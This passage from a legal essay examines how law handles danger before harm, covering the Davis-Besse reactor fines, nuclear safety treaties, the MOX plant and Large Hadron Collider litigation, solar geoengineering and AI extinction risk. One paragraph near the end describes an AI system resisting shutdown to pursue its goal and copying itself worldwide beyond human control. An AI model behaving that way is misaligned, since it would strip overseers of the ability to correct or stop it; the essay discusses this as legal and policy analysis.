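This was the added risk from cracked nozzles, on top of the plant's normal risk of between 1 in 25,000 and about 1 in 15,000 a year. For the seven extra weeks of operation, the NRC's written assessment gave an added chance of about 1 in 200,000, although its officials later denied having used that figure. (Seven fifty-seconds of the yearly figure would be closer to 1 in 140,000.)

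GAO's consultants found serious faults in the estimate. It left out corrosion of the lid, although leaking coolant had already caused corrosion at French reactors. It also gave no margin of error, and the consultants thought the margin would have been so wide that the estimate was of questionable value. Even without these corrections, the estimated risk was too high under the NRC's own guidance, which generally ruled out licence changes that added 1 in 100,000 or more to the yearly risk. The NRC replied that the risk would last only seven weeks and that it had accepted higher risks elsewhere.

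After the discovery, the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage during the reactor's last year before the shutdown at 6 in 1,000. That is more than a hundred times the 2001 estimate, but it also covers two further defects found during the long shutdown: debris that might have blocked the emergency cooling system, and pumps that the debris might have damaged. For the damaged lid alone, the added chance was above 1 in 10,000. The analysts again did not calculate a margin of error. They varied their assumptions instead, and some versions gave a risk of several in 100.

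The reactor had roughly a one-in-five chance of losing coolant that year, mostly through a small leak, according to the best estimates in the same analysis. That did not happen, so Davis-Besse's accident record showed no sign of a problem.

### What the authorities punished

In April 2005 the NRC proposed fines of $5.45 million, which FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid in full. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005) sets out five violations.

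| What the company did | Fine |
|---|---|
| Ran the reactor from 18 May 2000 to 16 February 2002 with a leak in the barrier that holds its coolant | $5,000,000 |
| Wilfully kept inaccurate records, which indicated that it had cleaned and inspected the whole lid | $110,000 |
| Wilfully restarted the reactor without finding and correcting the cause of the acid deposits | $110,000 |
| Wilfully failed to carry out its own procedure against acid corrosion | $110,000 |
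| Wilfully gave the NRC incomplete and inaccurate answers about cracked nozzles | $120,000 |

None of the five violations required an accident. One was running the reactor with a leak in that barrier, which the licence conditions prohibited, so the company would have been in violation even if the leak had corroded nothing. In the terms used for the two laboratories, this was an obligation of result, and the required result was a safety measure, like a sealed filter. The other four violations concerned things the company should have done or told the regulator.

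The NRC had to depart from its usual practice to impose the largest fine. When it graded a problem by its importance to safety, it did not usually consider a fine "absent actual consequences". A regulator meant to prevent accidents therefore normally treated the absence of harm as a reason not to impose a fine. The NRC made an exception because this problem was in its most serious category and the company had performed so badly.

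The NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) announced the largest fine the agency had ever proposed. But the law allowed up to $120,000 a day, or about $75 million for the leak alone. The agency explained that it wanted to deter rather than punish, and that the company had already suffered from the long shutdown, which cost $600 million according to ISHN, a trade publication. A company comparing the costs in advance would have had more reason to fear the repairs than the fine.

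In January 2006 the company agreed to pay a larger sum, $28 million, under a deferred prosecution agreement over false statements to the NRC. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency about past inspections. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the penalty reflected the revenue the company had earned by delaying the inspection. More than $23 million of it was fines, and $4.3 million went to community projects such as restoring wetlands.

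A jury convicted two men, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, of concealing facts and making false statements, and acquitted a third. Geisen received four months of home confinement and three years' probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Evidence about what someone knew can be as disputed as evidence about what might have happened. Although the jury had convicted Geisen, the NRC's own licensing board was not persuaded that he had known his information was false, and it set aside the five-year ban on nuclear work that the NRC had imposed on him.

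Davis-Besse is strong evidence that a legal system can define and punish unsafe conduct before a disaster, but weaker evidence that such rules prevent disasters. The NRC learned of the cavity because a nozzle moved during a repair, and it imposed the fines three years later. Its changes to inspections may have done more good than the fines. In 2010, one of the newly required inspections found flaws in 24 nozzles of the replacement lid before acid had weakened the steel.

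These were penalties under American law against a company. If Canada, on the other side of Lake Erie, had accused the United States of breaking the harm prevention duty, the argument would have been about the regulator's conduct. The United States could have answered that the operator had deceived the NRC, which wrote that it would have shut the reactor immediately if it had known about the leak. Canada could have pointed to the deposits that the inspectors saw, the abandoned shutdown order, and a risk estimate above the agency's own limit. Canada would have had most of this evidence only because American investigators published it. The investigators also found that the NRC had kept so few records of its reasons that they could not judge whether its decision was reasonable. The missing records might support a claim that the regulator was careless, but they would also make that claim harder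 to prove.

### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

States have accepted similar duties by treaty. A conference convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994. The treaty covers civil nuclear power plants on land and describes each state's duties as steps to take (IAEA, *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994).

Under article 7, a state must have safety rules, inspections, a licensing system that prohibits operating a plant without a licence, and the power to suspend or revoke licences. Article 8 requires it to keep its regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Article 14 requires safety assessments before construction and throughout a plant's life, along with tests and inspections to check that the plant's physical condition still matches its design. Under article 17, the state must have procedures for consulting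 neighbouring states that a proposed plant is likely to affect.

A state can fail to do any of these things without an accident. If it had no licensing system, it would be in breach even if every reactor ran perfectly. The operative articles do not make any duty depend on an accident. Article 1 lists preventing accidents among the treaty's aims, so the treaty as a whole could be read as creating an obligation to prevent an event, which a state breaks only when a reactor fails. But it would be odd to say that a state had complied with a duty to inspect its reactors when it had not inspected them, just because no accident had happened.

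Most of the duties are obligations of conduct because they require a state to "take the appropriate steps" towards some safety measure, which leaves governments a good deal of discretion. Article 6 requires all reasonably practicable improvements to plants that existed when a state joined. A government that cannot bring such a plant up to standard should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible, but may consider the country's energy supply and the economic effects when choosing the date. A government accused of keeping a dangerous reactor open could therefore dispute both which improvements were practicable and how soon it had to close the reactor.

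The treaty is also weak on enforcement. Its preamble calls it an "incentive Convention". Each state reports on what it has done, and the other parties discuss the reports in confidential debates at meetings no more than three years apart. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, article 29 requires them to consult at one of these meetings. The treaty is good evidence that states will accept duties they can break without causing damage, but it provides no court to decide whether a state has broken one.

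### Harm that builds towards a threshold

Some dangers don't fit neatly into either pattern. At Davis-Besse, acid corroded the lid over years, as slowly as the chromium built up in the lake, but the resulting accident would have been sudden. The danger looked sudden because nobody was measuring the steel. A proper cleaning and inspection in 2000 could have revealed the gradual damage while there was time to correct it. In cases like this, due diligence has to include checking for slow processes that could lead to a sudden failure.

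The same can happen with pollution. Suppose ten countries around a lake each add one tonne of phosphorus a year, and none of it leaves. The water stays clear until the lake holds about 100 tonnes, and then algae take over in a single summer and kill the fish. After nine years the lake holds 90 tonnes. The fish are still healthy, so measuring them would not reveal that disaster is a year away, but measuring the phosphorus would.

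This works only if scientists know the threshold. If they know only that it lies between 60 and 140 tonnes, the risk of losing the fish begins in the sixth year, and a ban at that point would not remove the phosphorus already in the water. The countries would have the measurements typical of gradual harm but, like the reactor's government, could not find the limit by experiment.

Each country might also argue that its own tonne a year could not kill a single fish. The International Court of Justice answers this argument for greenhouse gases in paragraphs 276 to 279 of its 2025 climate opinion. It accepts that conduct leading to emissions can trigger the duty to prevent harm even when that conduct is environmentally insignificant in isolation. Because the risk comes from states' combined emissions, they have to avert it through a co-ordinated response, although they contribute to it in "markedly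 different ways". On this reasoning, a country on the lake could not excuse itself by pointing to the other nine countries, but it would not have to save the lake alone.

The duty applies before any harm and, under paragraph 274, also after some harm has happened if more may follow. The lake's countries would therefore have a duty both while the fish were healthy and after the first ones died. Since the required care increases with the risk, they would have to do more at 90 tonnes than at 40.

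The Court applied its reasoning on cumulative harm to an easier case than the lake, because climate change was already doing measurable damage. Proving a cumulative danger that had harmed nobody would depend much more on scientists' models. The Court wrote that whether a specific harm or risk to a particular state counts as an effect of climate change has to be decided case by case.

It is less clear whether the same reasoning covers many separate risks of sudden catastrophe. Suppose 400 reactors each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster a year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 1 in 250 each year, and about 18% over fifty years. A government might argue that its own ten reactors add very little to this total. The Court's answer to small emitters seems to apply, since states have to assess the cumulative effects of what they permit. But the Court was describing activities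 whose effects combine, as gases do in the atmosphere. The reactors' risks can be added together, but each reactor could cause a disaster on its own, and the victims would know which government had licensed it.

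## Going to court before harm has occurred

A state can be in breach of a duty even when nobody can take it to court. Suppose State B's neighbour learns in March that the ministry has left the laboratory's faulty filters in place, and wants a judge to order repairs. The neighbour must have an interest that the court recognises, such as its own cattle, and the danger must be near enough to justify acting now. It must also prove the danger before any animals have died. Because no harm has happened yet, it can ask for new filters but not for compensation. Private citizens who sue a company or their own government face similar requirements, which are stricter in some legal systems than in others.

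### Duties owed to every state

State B's neighbour has an obvious interest because the virus threatens its farms. It is less obvious who may complain about a danger to the high seas or the atmosphere, which belong to no state. The International Court of Justice answered this question for greenhouse gases in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025, paragraphs 440 to 443). It held that each state owes all other states its duties to protect the climate, because all states have a common interest in protecting the atmosphere and the high seas. Lawyers call such duties obligations *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all".

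Any state may therefore complain when another breaks one of these duties under customary law, even if the breach has not injured it. If the duty comes from a climate treaty, any other party to the treaty may complain. A state that is not injured may demand that the breach stop, that the other state promise not to repeat it, and that any victims receive reparation, but it may not claim reparation for itself. For example, a landlocked country could demand that a large emitter regulate its power stations and compensate an island state for damage to its coast.

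This restriction hardly matters before harm occurs, when cessation is the main remedy for everyone. Under paragraph 447, cessation may require a state to revoke the laws, permits or other measures that make up the wrongful act. The Court added that a breach does not end the original duty. By the same reasoning, State B's ministry would still have to replace the filters after missing its deadline, and might have to withdraw the laboratory's licence until it had replaced them.

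It is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond the climate. In Völkerrechtsblog, Brunnée infers that states owe all harm prevention duties to all other states, including the duties to assess risks and to consult. But paragraph 440 concerns greenhouse gas emissions, and the Court based its conclusion on the common interest in places that all states share. This reasoning would cover a mine that threatened the deep ocean, but not a cattle virus that threatened one neighbour. A country on another continent would struggle to show that it had an interest in State B's filters.

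Even when a state has a recognised interest, the International Court of Justice can decide the dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, whether in a treaty, by a general declaration or for that case alone. Many breaches of duties owed to the whole world may therefore never come before a judge.

### Interim orders and the MOX plant

Cases between states often take years, and a reactor could fail in the meantime. International courts can therefore order provisional measures, which protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. Before ordering them, the International Court of Justice considers whether it appears to have jurisdiction, whether the rights claimed are plausible, and whether there is a real and imminent risk that those rights will suffer irreparable harm before it decides the case.

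The Court can order a state to prevent harm without first finding a breach. In 1993 it ordered Serbia to prevent genocide, although on its later reasoning Serbia could not yet have been responsible for failing to prevent the Srebrenica killings, because they had not happened. So a court could act before harm occurred even if a breach required harm, though the 1993 order did not prevent the massacre.

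The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered a request of this kind about a nuclear plant in 2001. That October, the United Kingdom authorised a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel out of material from spent fuel. Ireland began arbitration under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, but no arbitrators were in place yet, so it asked the Tribunal to suspend the authorisation before the plant started up around 20 December.

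In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Ireland argued that the United Kingdom had not properly assessed the plant's effects on the sea or the risk of a terrorist attack. It also argued that starting the plant would be nearly irreversible, because adding no more plutonium would not undo the effects of having introduced it. In Ireland's view, the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that the plant would do no harm. The United Kingdom replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small", that Ireland had not proved otherwise, and that the plant could still be decommissioned, although this would be difficult and expensive.

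The Tribunal refused to suspend the authorisation. The Convention allowed suspension only in urgent cases, where serious harm to the sea or to either side's rights was likely before the arbitrators took over. According to the Tribunal's press release, *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001), they were due to take over in early February 2002. The judges also recorded British assurances that the plant would cause no extra shipments of radioactive material by sea for several months. They did not decide how large the risk was or which side had to prove it.

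A test that covers only two months works against anyone who fears a sudden catastrophe. A neglected reactor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year has only about a 1-in-6,000 chance in any two months, although the danger will last for decades if nobody corrects it. The short period was sensible because the arbitrators could change the order once they took office. But a state that fears a sudden accident may fail the same test each time it asks for an interim order.

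The judges unanimously made an order that Ireland had not requested. It required the two governments to consult each other at once, exchange information about the plant's possible consequences, monitor its risks, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. The judges based the order on the duty to cooperate and on "prudence and caution", without finding that the plant was likely to cause serious harm. Such an order is far less burdensome than a shutdown, so a court can reasonably make it on weaker evidence. It may also produce the evidence that the complaining state lacks.

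### The right to life

Individuals cannot bring cases between states, but they can sometimes rely on human rights treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to protect the right to life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, says in General Comment 36 that states must take adequate measures against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private companies. A state can violate this duty even if nobody dies.

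For threats to life, the Committee has expressly adopted a position that the International Court of Justice has stated less clearly for the environment. The Committee also considers that the duty covers people abroad if an activity has a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on them. The United States disputes this. The Committee can only make recommendations, and individuals can complain to it only about states that have accepted the complaints procedure.

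The European Court of Human Rights can give binding judgments, but its usual test for threats from private people is stricter. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), it required proof that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to life and did not take reasonable measures to avoid it. The neighbours of a reactor with a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster each year might persuade judges that the risk was real, but would find it harder to show that it was immediate. The Human Rights Committee's foreseeability test does not require the danger to be so close.

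A risk can be "immediate" even if disaster is not about to happen. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul had killed people living nearby. The European Court treated the risk as immediate although it had existed long before the explosion. People living next to a corroding chemical tank could argue that their risk is immediate too, but judges may find it easier to call a risk immediate once it has killed someone.

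The European Court also expects states to set rules for licensing, operating and supervising dangerous activities. A resident can prove that a state lacks such rules without calculating the chance of an accident, but she may still have to show that their absence puts her own life at risk.

### Why damages need damage and injunctions do not

In national private law, damages are money awarded for a loss that has already happened, while an injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. A person suing for negligence must prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused an injury. In *The Black Hole Case*, the American law professor Eric Johnson (2009) gives the example of a driver who is careless all day but hits nobody. The driver may have broken traffic law, but no pedestrian can sue him for negligence.

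A court can grant an injunction earlier because its purpose is to prevent the injury. Courts regularly grant injunctions against domestic violence before any physical injury, and against the misuse of trade secrets before any misuse has occurred. Outside such areas, as Johnson explains, American judges seldom forbid conduct merely because it is careless. The injury may never happen, and a potential victim often does not know who will cause it. Where the danger is obvious, the police or a regulator can usually deal with it faster than a court.

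Judges can forbid careless conduct when lives are at stake. In 1982, patients at a psychiatric hospital asked a federal court in New York to stop a homeless shelter from opening next door. The court accepted that it could forbid a threat to human life before anyone was hurt, but refused the injunction because the patients had not proved the danger. In an 1892 case, another New York court refused to stop a builder from blasting rock, although the blasts had already damaged the house next door. The court feared that treating all blasting as unlawful would end public improvements in the city. It told the homeowner that he could return with enough evidence of irreparable injury.

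A 1946 case from Kentucky shows when a small chance of disaster can be enough for an injunction. A coal company was removing the pillars of coal that held up the roof of its mine, and the owner of a railway below the mountain feared that the ground above the mine would slip onto the track. Experts disagreed about the danger. The trial judge thought that slipping was possible and even probable, but that a landslide would kill people only if it coincided with a passing train. He refused an injunction because it would cost the coal company far more than it would benefit the railway.

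The appeals court reversed this decision. If earth only blocked the track, the coal company could pay to clear it, but money could not compensate for passengers' deaths. The judges wrote that a court of equity (one that can grant injunctions) "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

The facts of the case support a narrower rule than that sentence, which, taken literally, would forbid railways as well as mines, since trains sometimes kill people. The trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and everyone could understand how falling earth might hit a train. The case is therefore good authority for an injunction against a laboratory where inspectors have found leaking filters and know how a virus could escape. It is much weaker authority for an injunction based on fear of a disaster that no one has shown to be possible.

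### Standing in American courts

A federal court in the United States will not consider whether an activity is dangerous unless the person suing has standing, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to bring the case. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court required an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent. The defendant's conduct must also cause the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

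Future harm can meet the injury requirement for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", although it acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a substantial risk of harm. It has not said how likely the harm must be for the risk to count as substantial. If the Court considered only probability, the neighbours of a reactor with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster might lose. They would have a better argument if it also considered the severity of the harm, as the D.C. Circuit did when it interpreted the law on lead in petrol.

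The remedy a plaintiff seeks also affects standing. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit-reporting company that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court held that people whose misleading reports had never reached a lender or other business could not claim damages for the risk alone that they might have. But it accepted that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk of harm can support a request for an injunction.

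### The Large Hadron Collider

The lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider were an extreme test of these rules. The collider is a ring about 27 kilometres long under the French-Swiss border. CERN, the European organisation for particle physics, built it to smash protons and atomic nuclei together. A few critics feared that the collisions would create a microscopic black hole, which would sink into the earth, grow and eventually swallow the planet.

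Physicists who studied the danger concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They argued in part that cosmic rays have struck the earth and much denser stars at even higher energies for billions of years, and those stars still exist. That record is much longer than any reactor's, but it is evidence of safety only if the collisions in space are similar enough to those in the machine.

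In 2008 opponents sued in several countries. A Swiss court dismissed one case because a treaty gave CERN immunity in Switzerland. According to Johnson, the European Court of Human Rights sent a short email refusing to order a halt and gave no reasons.

In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the United States government, which had helped pay for the collider. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case because the government's involvement was too limited for the Act to give her jurisdiction. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that their debate mattered to people other than physicists, but suggested that it belonged in politics. A win under the Act would only have paused the project until the government completed its study.

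In 2010, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal for lack of standing. Wagner had claimed only that the experiments might have harmful consequences, and the judges held that a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury.

In Germany, a woman tried to make her government use its membership of CERN to keep the collider from running at full power. In February 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take her case because she had not coherently explained how the disaster could happen. General distrust of accepted physics was not enough, and the enormous size of the alleged harm did not excuse her from giving an explanation. The judges reasoned that people could otherwise stop any research project by inventing a suitable warning about it.

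MIT Technology Review's *The Case of the Collider and the Great Black Hole* (2010) observed that legal actions had failed because of jurisdiction, not the safety question. That is true of the Swiss case and the first Hawaiian decision. The German judges came closer to the safety question by asking whether the complaint described a danger worth investigating, but they did not hear experts and decide who was right.

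### When judges cannot check the physics

A plaintiff who had found a court that could hear the case would have asked for a preliminary injunction to stop CERN's collider before a full trial. Under one American test, a judge can grant an injunction if the case raises serious questions and denying it would cause the plaintiff much more hardship than granting it would cause the defendant. Losing the planet would be incomparably worse than idling thousands of scientists for years, so the outcome would depend on whether the scientific questions were serious. The judge might have to decide this at a hearing only ten days after CERN received notice.

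Multiplying the probability by the loss does not help. If the loss of the earth counts as infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, while a probability of zero gives none. As Johnson points out, the physicists' phrase "no risk of any significance" could mean either a very small probability or zero.

Using finite numbers only hides the difficulty. Richard Posner, an American judge, had earlier estimated the value of an older collider on Long Island over ten years. He put its benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He assumed a 1-in-10-million chance each year that it would destroy the earth, or about 1 in a million over the whole period, and valued that loss at $500 trillion:

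$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − (1 in 1 million × $500 trillion) = −$100 million

On Posner's figures, the experiment was not worth running. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the loss to $180 trillion, which turned the result into a gain of about $1.1 billion. His figures were no less reasonable than those of Posner, who admitted that he had plucked his estimate of the benefits out of the air. With Posner's other figures unchanged, the experiment would have broken even at a yearly chance of disaster of 1 in 12.5 million instead of 1 in 10 million, and no physicist could tell those two probabilities apart.

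A judge who cannot assess the physics will need experts, and Johnson objects that every expert in this case has a personal stake. Particle physicists may fear that testifying against CERN would damage their careers, while its critics fear that the experiment will kill them. American judges deciding whether to admit scientific evidence may consider whether a theory can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. But the critics' theory could be confirmed only if the experiment destroyed the earth. A court that relied on general acceptance would be asking particle physicists whether their own field had judged its experiment correctly. Johnson argues that this would prevent courts from reviewing the physicists' decisions about safety.

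A few weeks before the collider's planned opening, the CERN physicist John Ellis told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the machine working. Johnson replies that this would not have answered them, because in the scenarios they feared, a black hole could grow unnoticed inside the earth for a long time. A period without an accident would prove little about the collider's safety, just as it would prove little about the safety of a neglected reactor.

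Johnson's argument about bias is weaker than it first appears. A wish to protect their careers is a poor reason for physicists to hide a danger that would kill them and their families. It might more plausibly make them overconfident. If so, a court should look for signs of carelessness rather than discount everything physicists say about physics.

The German judges' objection remains even if experts are biased. If a judge stopped every experiment she did not understand, anyone with a frightening theory could halt research. Johnson accepts this, writing that courts would become "marionettes" that frivolous objectors could use to stop any complicated project. But he also thinks that refusing to hear such cases would place some dangerous decisions outside the law. He maintains this position in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) and warns that the way people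 frame questions of risk can shield an experiment from challenge.

Johnson proposed that judges examine how scientists reached their conclusion, even if they cannot check the conclusion itself. A judge could consider whether the theory might be defective, whether the calculations might contain mistakes, and whether the scientists had been careless, too trusting, or influenced by money or loyalty. Highly trained people have missed fatal flaws before, as in the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. A judge could also notice if CERN had left a simple objection unanswered, as Johnson thought it arguably had with a paper by one critic, Rainer Plaga.

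GAO's consultants used a similar method at Davis-Besse when they criticised how the regulator had reached its risk estimate. A court could make such findings with the help of scientists from other fields. The method works less well for the collider. At Davis-Besse, everyone agreed that acid could eat through steel and that a broken lid could cause an accident. The collider disaster may be physically impossible, and a mistake in a safety paper would not make it possible. Every large project also has some mistakes in its paperwork, so a judge who counted each one against the scientists could still stop any experiment.

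A court could reduce this problem by first requiring, as the German judges did, a coherent account of how the harm would happen. The people suing would have to identify a mechanism that qualified scientists could examine, and respond to the strongest evidence against it, but they would not have to prove the account correct. For the collider, they would also have to explain why the dense stars have survived. This requirement resembles the test of plausible indications in the law of the sea, and it would exclude much conjecture without requiring proof that a disaster was likely.

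If the account passed, the court could try other remedies before ordering a halt. The judges in the MOX case ordered the two governments to share information and monitor the risks, and Wagner and Sancho wanted the American government to prepare an environmental study. A court could order an independent safety review while construction continued, and leave the decision on an injunction until the machine was ready to run. Independent reviewers would be hard to find, because most people who can check the calculations work in the same field as the experimenters.

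## Applying states' duty to solar geoengineering and advanced AI

No country uses solar geoengineering yet, so any legal limit on it has to apply before it causes harm. In one version, aeroplanes would constantly spray tiny reflective particles into the stratosphere. Supporters hope this would give states more time to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. But the spraying might disrupt the monsoon, change rainfall and damage the ozone layer. One country could start spraying on its own, and the effects would cross borders.

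Stopping suddenly could also be disastrous. The particles would offset warming without removing the gases that cause it, so temperatures would rise rapidly if the spraying ended. Scientists call this termination shock. Some programmes might have to continue for centuries. If there were a 1% chance each year that a war or a financial crisis ended the spraying, the chance of this happening at least once in a hundred years would be about 63%. A short interruption might do little damage, but a state that starts spraying is relying on future governments to continue it.

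### Three readings of the duty

Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*, considers three ways to read the harm prevention duty for this technology. Writing two months before the International Court of Justice gave its climate opinion, she reported that no judgment had yet found a breach of the duty's forward-looking part, meaning a breach without material harm.

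On the strictest reading, the duty bans a technology in advance if it is incompatible with preventing harm. At a minimum, no state could deploy solar geoengineering until scientists had ruled out cross-border harm with certainty. Sulyok compares this approach with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and with the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI because of the risks they pose to people. She also cites the 2024 climate opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Under that opinion, states must take all necessary measures to ensure that greenhouse gas emissions under their control do not damage other states, which some lawyers think ultimately means phasing out fossil fuels.

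A less strict reading permits the technology with safeguards. In 1996 the International Court of Justice did not find that the environmental harm nuclear weapons could cause made them illegal, but it did require states to take environmental factors into account. The International Law Commission's non-binding 2021 guidelines on protecting the atmosphere take a similar approach to geoengineering, calling for prudence and caution, full disclosure and environmental impact assessments. Sulyok objects that it is hard to say what prudence or transparency requires of a particular project, and that negotiators who try to define them may weaken the rules. This reading also assumes that a state can deploy the technology without harming others, which some scientific projections contradict.

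Under the most permissive reading, a state may go ahead with the project, and the duty covers only the side effects. The state would have to assess the project and take some steps to make harm less likely or less severe. If harm followed, the state would have to deal with it, for example by compensating farmers whose rains had failed.

Sulyok argues that, under the permissive reading, the duty no longer requires prevention. In the Bosnian Genocide judgment, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state that actively took part in genocide cannot have satisfied its duty to prevent it. Sulyok argues that a state likewise cannot satisfy a duty to prevent environmental harm while knowingly causing it. The analogy works if harm is practically certain, as it would be if every climate model predicted that the spraying would weaken a neighbour's monsoon. It is less convincing if harm is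 only possible, because risking an event is different from taking part in it.

Her argument about the level of care is stronger. The 2024 law of the sea opinion called due diligence against greenhouse gas pollution "highly demanding". Where the risk of serious and irreversible harm is high, states must take all necessary measures and follow the best available science. A government that carried out a routine study, set aside some money for victims and started spraying would fall well short of that standard. The 2025 climate opinion, which tied the duty to risk, makes the permissive reading even harder to defend.

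Sulyok slightly overstates her case when she says that the permissive reading confines states to remedying harm that has already happened. On her own description, it also requires an assessment and steps to reduce the risk. The better objection is that this reading would allow a government to take all these steps, learn that the project was extremely dangerous, and still go ahead.

The ban has weaknesses too. States banned chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and the European Union prohibited certain uses of AI by legislation, which shows that lawmakers can ban a technology in advance but not that customary law has already banned one. In December 2024, the European Union's chief scientific advisers recommended an EU-wide moratorium on deploying solar geoengineering, but their advice doesn't show that customary law already bans it either. Due diligence requires states to make an effort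 to prevent harm, whereas a ban that lasts until harm is impossible requires a guarantee that no harm will occur. No dam or reactor could meet that standard. Sulyok herself notes that a duty to phase out fossil fuels could rest on the damage they have already done, while a ban on solar geoengineering would have to rest on prevention alone.

Permission under safeguards fits the rest of the law best, but it can have the same effect as a ban in some cases. If a government could not explain who would pay for the aeroplanes in forty years, or what it would do if the monsoon failed, its safeguards would not address the main dangers, and due diligence would probably require it not to start. A small outdoor experiment is different, because a few kilograms of particles could not cause termination shock. Sulyok leaves open whether research requires the same care as deployment.

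Governments could not easily escape the duty by signing a treaty that allowed solar geoengineering. States can agree to depart from customary law among themselves, but their treaty cannot oblige other countries to accept the damage. In theory, states could change the customary rule itself, but Sulyok argues that this would require the support of the countries likely to suffer, as well as those able to deploy the technology. Such support seems unlikely, since at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024 African governments refused even to discuss a Swiss proposal for more research.

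### An argument from the risk of extinction

Unlike solar geoengineering, advanced AI is already on sale around the world. States plausibly already have a duty to protect people from the worst harm that more powerful systems might cause, but few people would claim that international law forbids the technology altogether.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for such a duty in four steps.

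1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse states from acting against serious or irreversible threats.
2. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero.
3. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, even if the threats are uncertain or come from private companies.
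4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The first premise goes further than courts have. Treaties on the climate, the oceans, biodiversity, chemicals and food safety contain versions of precaution, and Druzin and colleagues infer that precaution now applies to dangerous technologies in general. Their footnotes also cite contrary authorities. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote that the principle had yet to receive "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel reported that lawyers were still debating whether precaution was a general rule of international law. The 2025 climate opinion strengthened precaution considerably, but only within environmental law.

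Even where precaution applies, it may only permit a state to act, not require it to. In a dispute over asbestos, for example, the WTO held that a government setting health policy may rely on a respected minority of scientists. This would help a state defend strict AI rules against another state's challenge under a trade treaty, but it would not help a citizen whose government had no rules. The seabed and climate opinions are better authority for an obligation to act, because they connect precaution with due diligence. Druzin and colleagues would also make developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in the Pulp Mills case.

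The second premise is almost certainly true, but the law of the sea test requires plausible indications, and a risk above zero is not enough to meet it. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey is good evidence that qualified people take the danger seriously, but it does not show how the catastrophe would happen.

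The article does describe how people could lose control of an AI system. A system built to pursue a goal might resist shutdown, since it could not reach the goal once it was off. Developers also find it hard to define a goal precisely enough to keep a system from pursuing it in a harmful way. If such a system became far more capable than people and copied itself to computers around the world, people might be unable to stop it.

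This account would probably be coherent enough for the German judges in the collider case. Researchers can also test parts of it safely, for instance by checking in a laboratory whether a system evades its controls. The steps from such behaviour to human extinction are much more speculative. John McGinnis, an American law professor whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain, while experts disagree about whether the existential risk is real. He thinks regulators should wait until they know more.

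Courts have supported the third premise mainly for familiar dangers. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to protect life to a reservoir close to people's homes and to a natural disaster. The Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 is broader, but it endorses precaution specifically for environmental damage, climate change and unsustainable development. In a 2022 case against Australia, the Committee considered threats to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, but found no violation of the right to life. In a 1997 case about access to a court, the European Court ruled against people living near a Swiss power station who objected to its new licence. They had not shown that the station put them in specific, grave and imminent danger.

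In all these cases, people understood how the danger could kill someone. A court would have to go further to apply the right to life to a danger whose existence experts dispute. Still, the right to life has a practical advantage over precaution as a free-standing principle, because several international bodies can already hear human rights complaints.

A government that has received credible warnings about AI should therefore investigate them and make sure it has the legal power to intervene. That conclusion is defensible, but the broader one, that states must regulate AI to prevent extinction, is too strong. States have some freedom to choose how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave open what form regulation should take. A government that studied the most advanced systems carefully and concluded that extinction was a remote possibility might have met its duty, even if it imposed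 few limits on developers.

### Physical damage and other harm

States could also rely on the duty to prevent harm, which they owe to each other. But the International Law Commission limited its 2001 articles to physical consequences, so the activity must have a physical quality and the harm must result from that quality. The articles would cover a data centre fire whose smoke poisoned people across a border, but not a chatbot that caused a run on a foreign bank by spreading false rumours.

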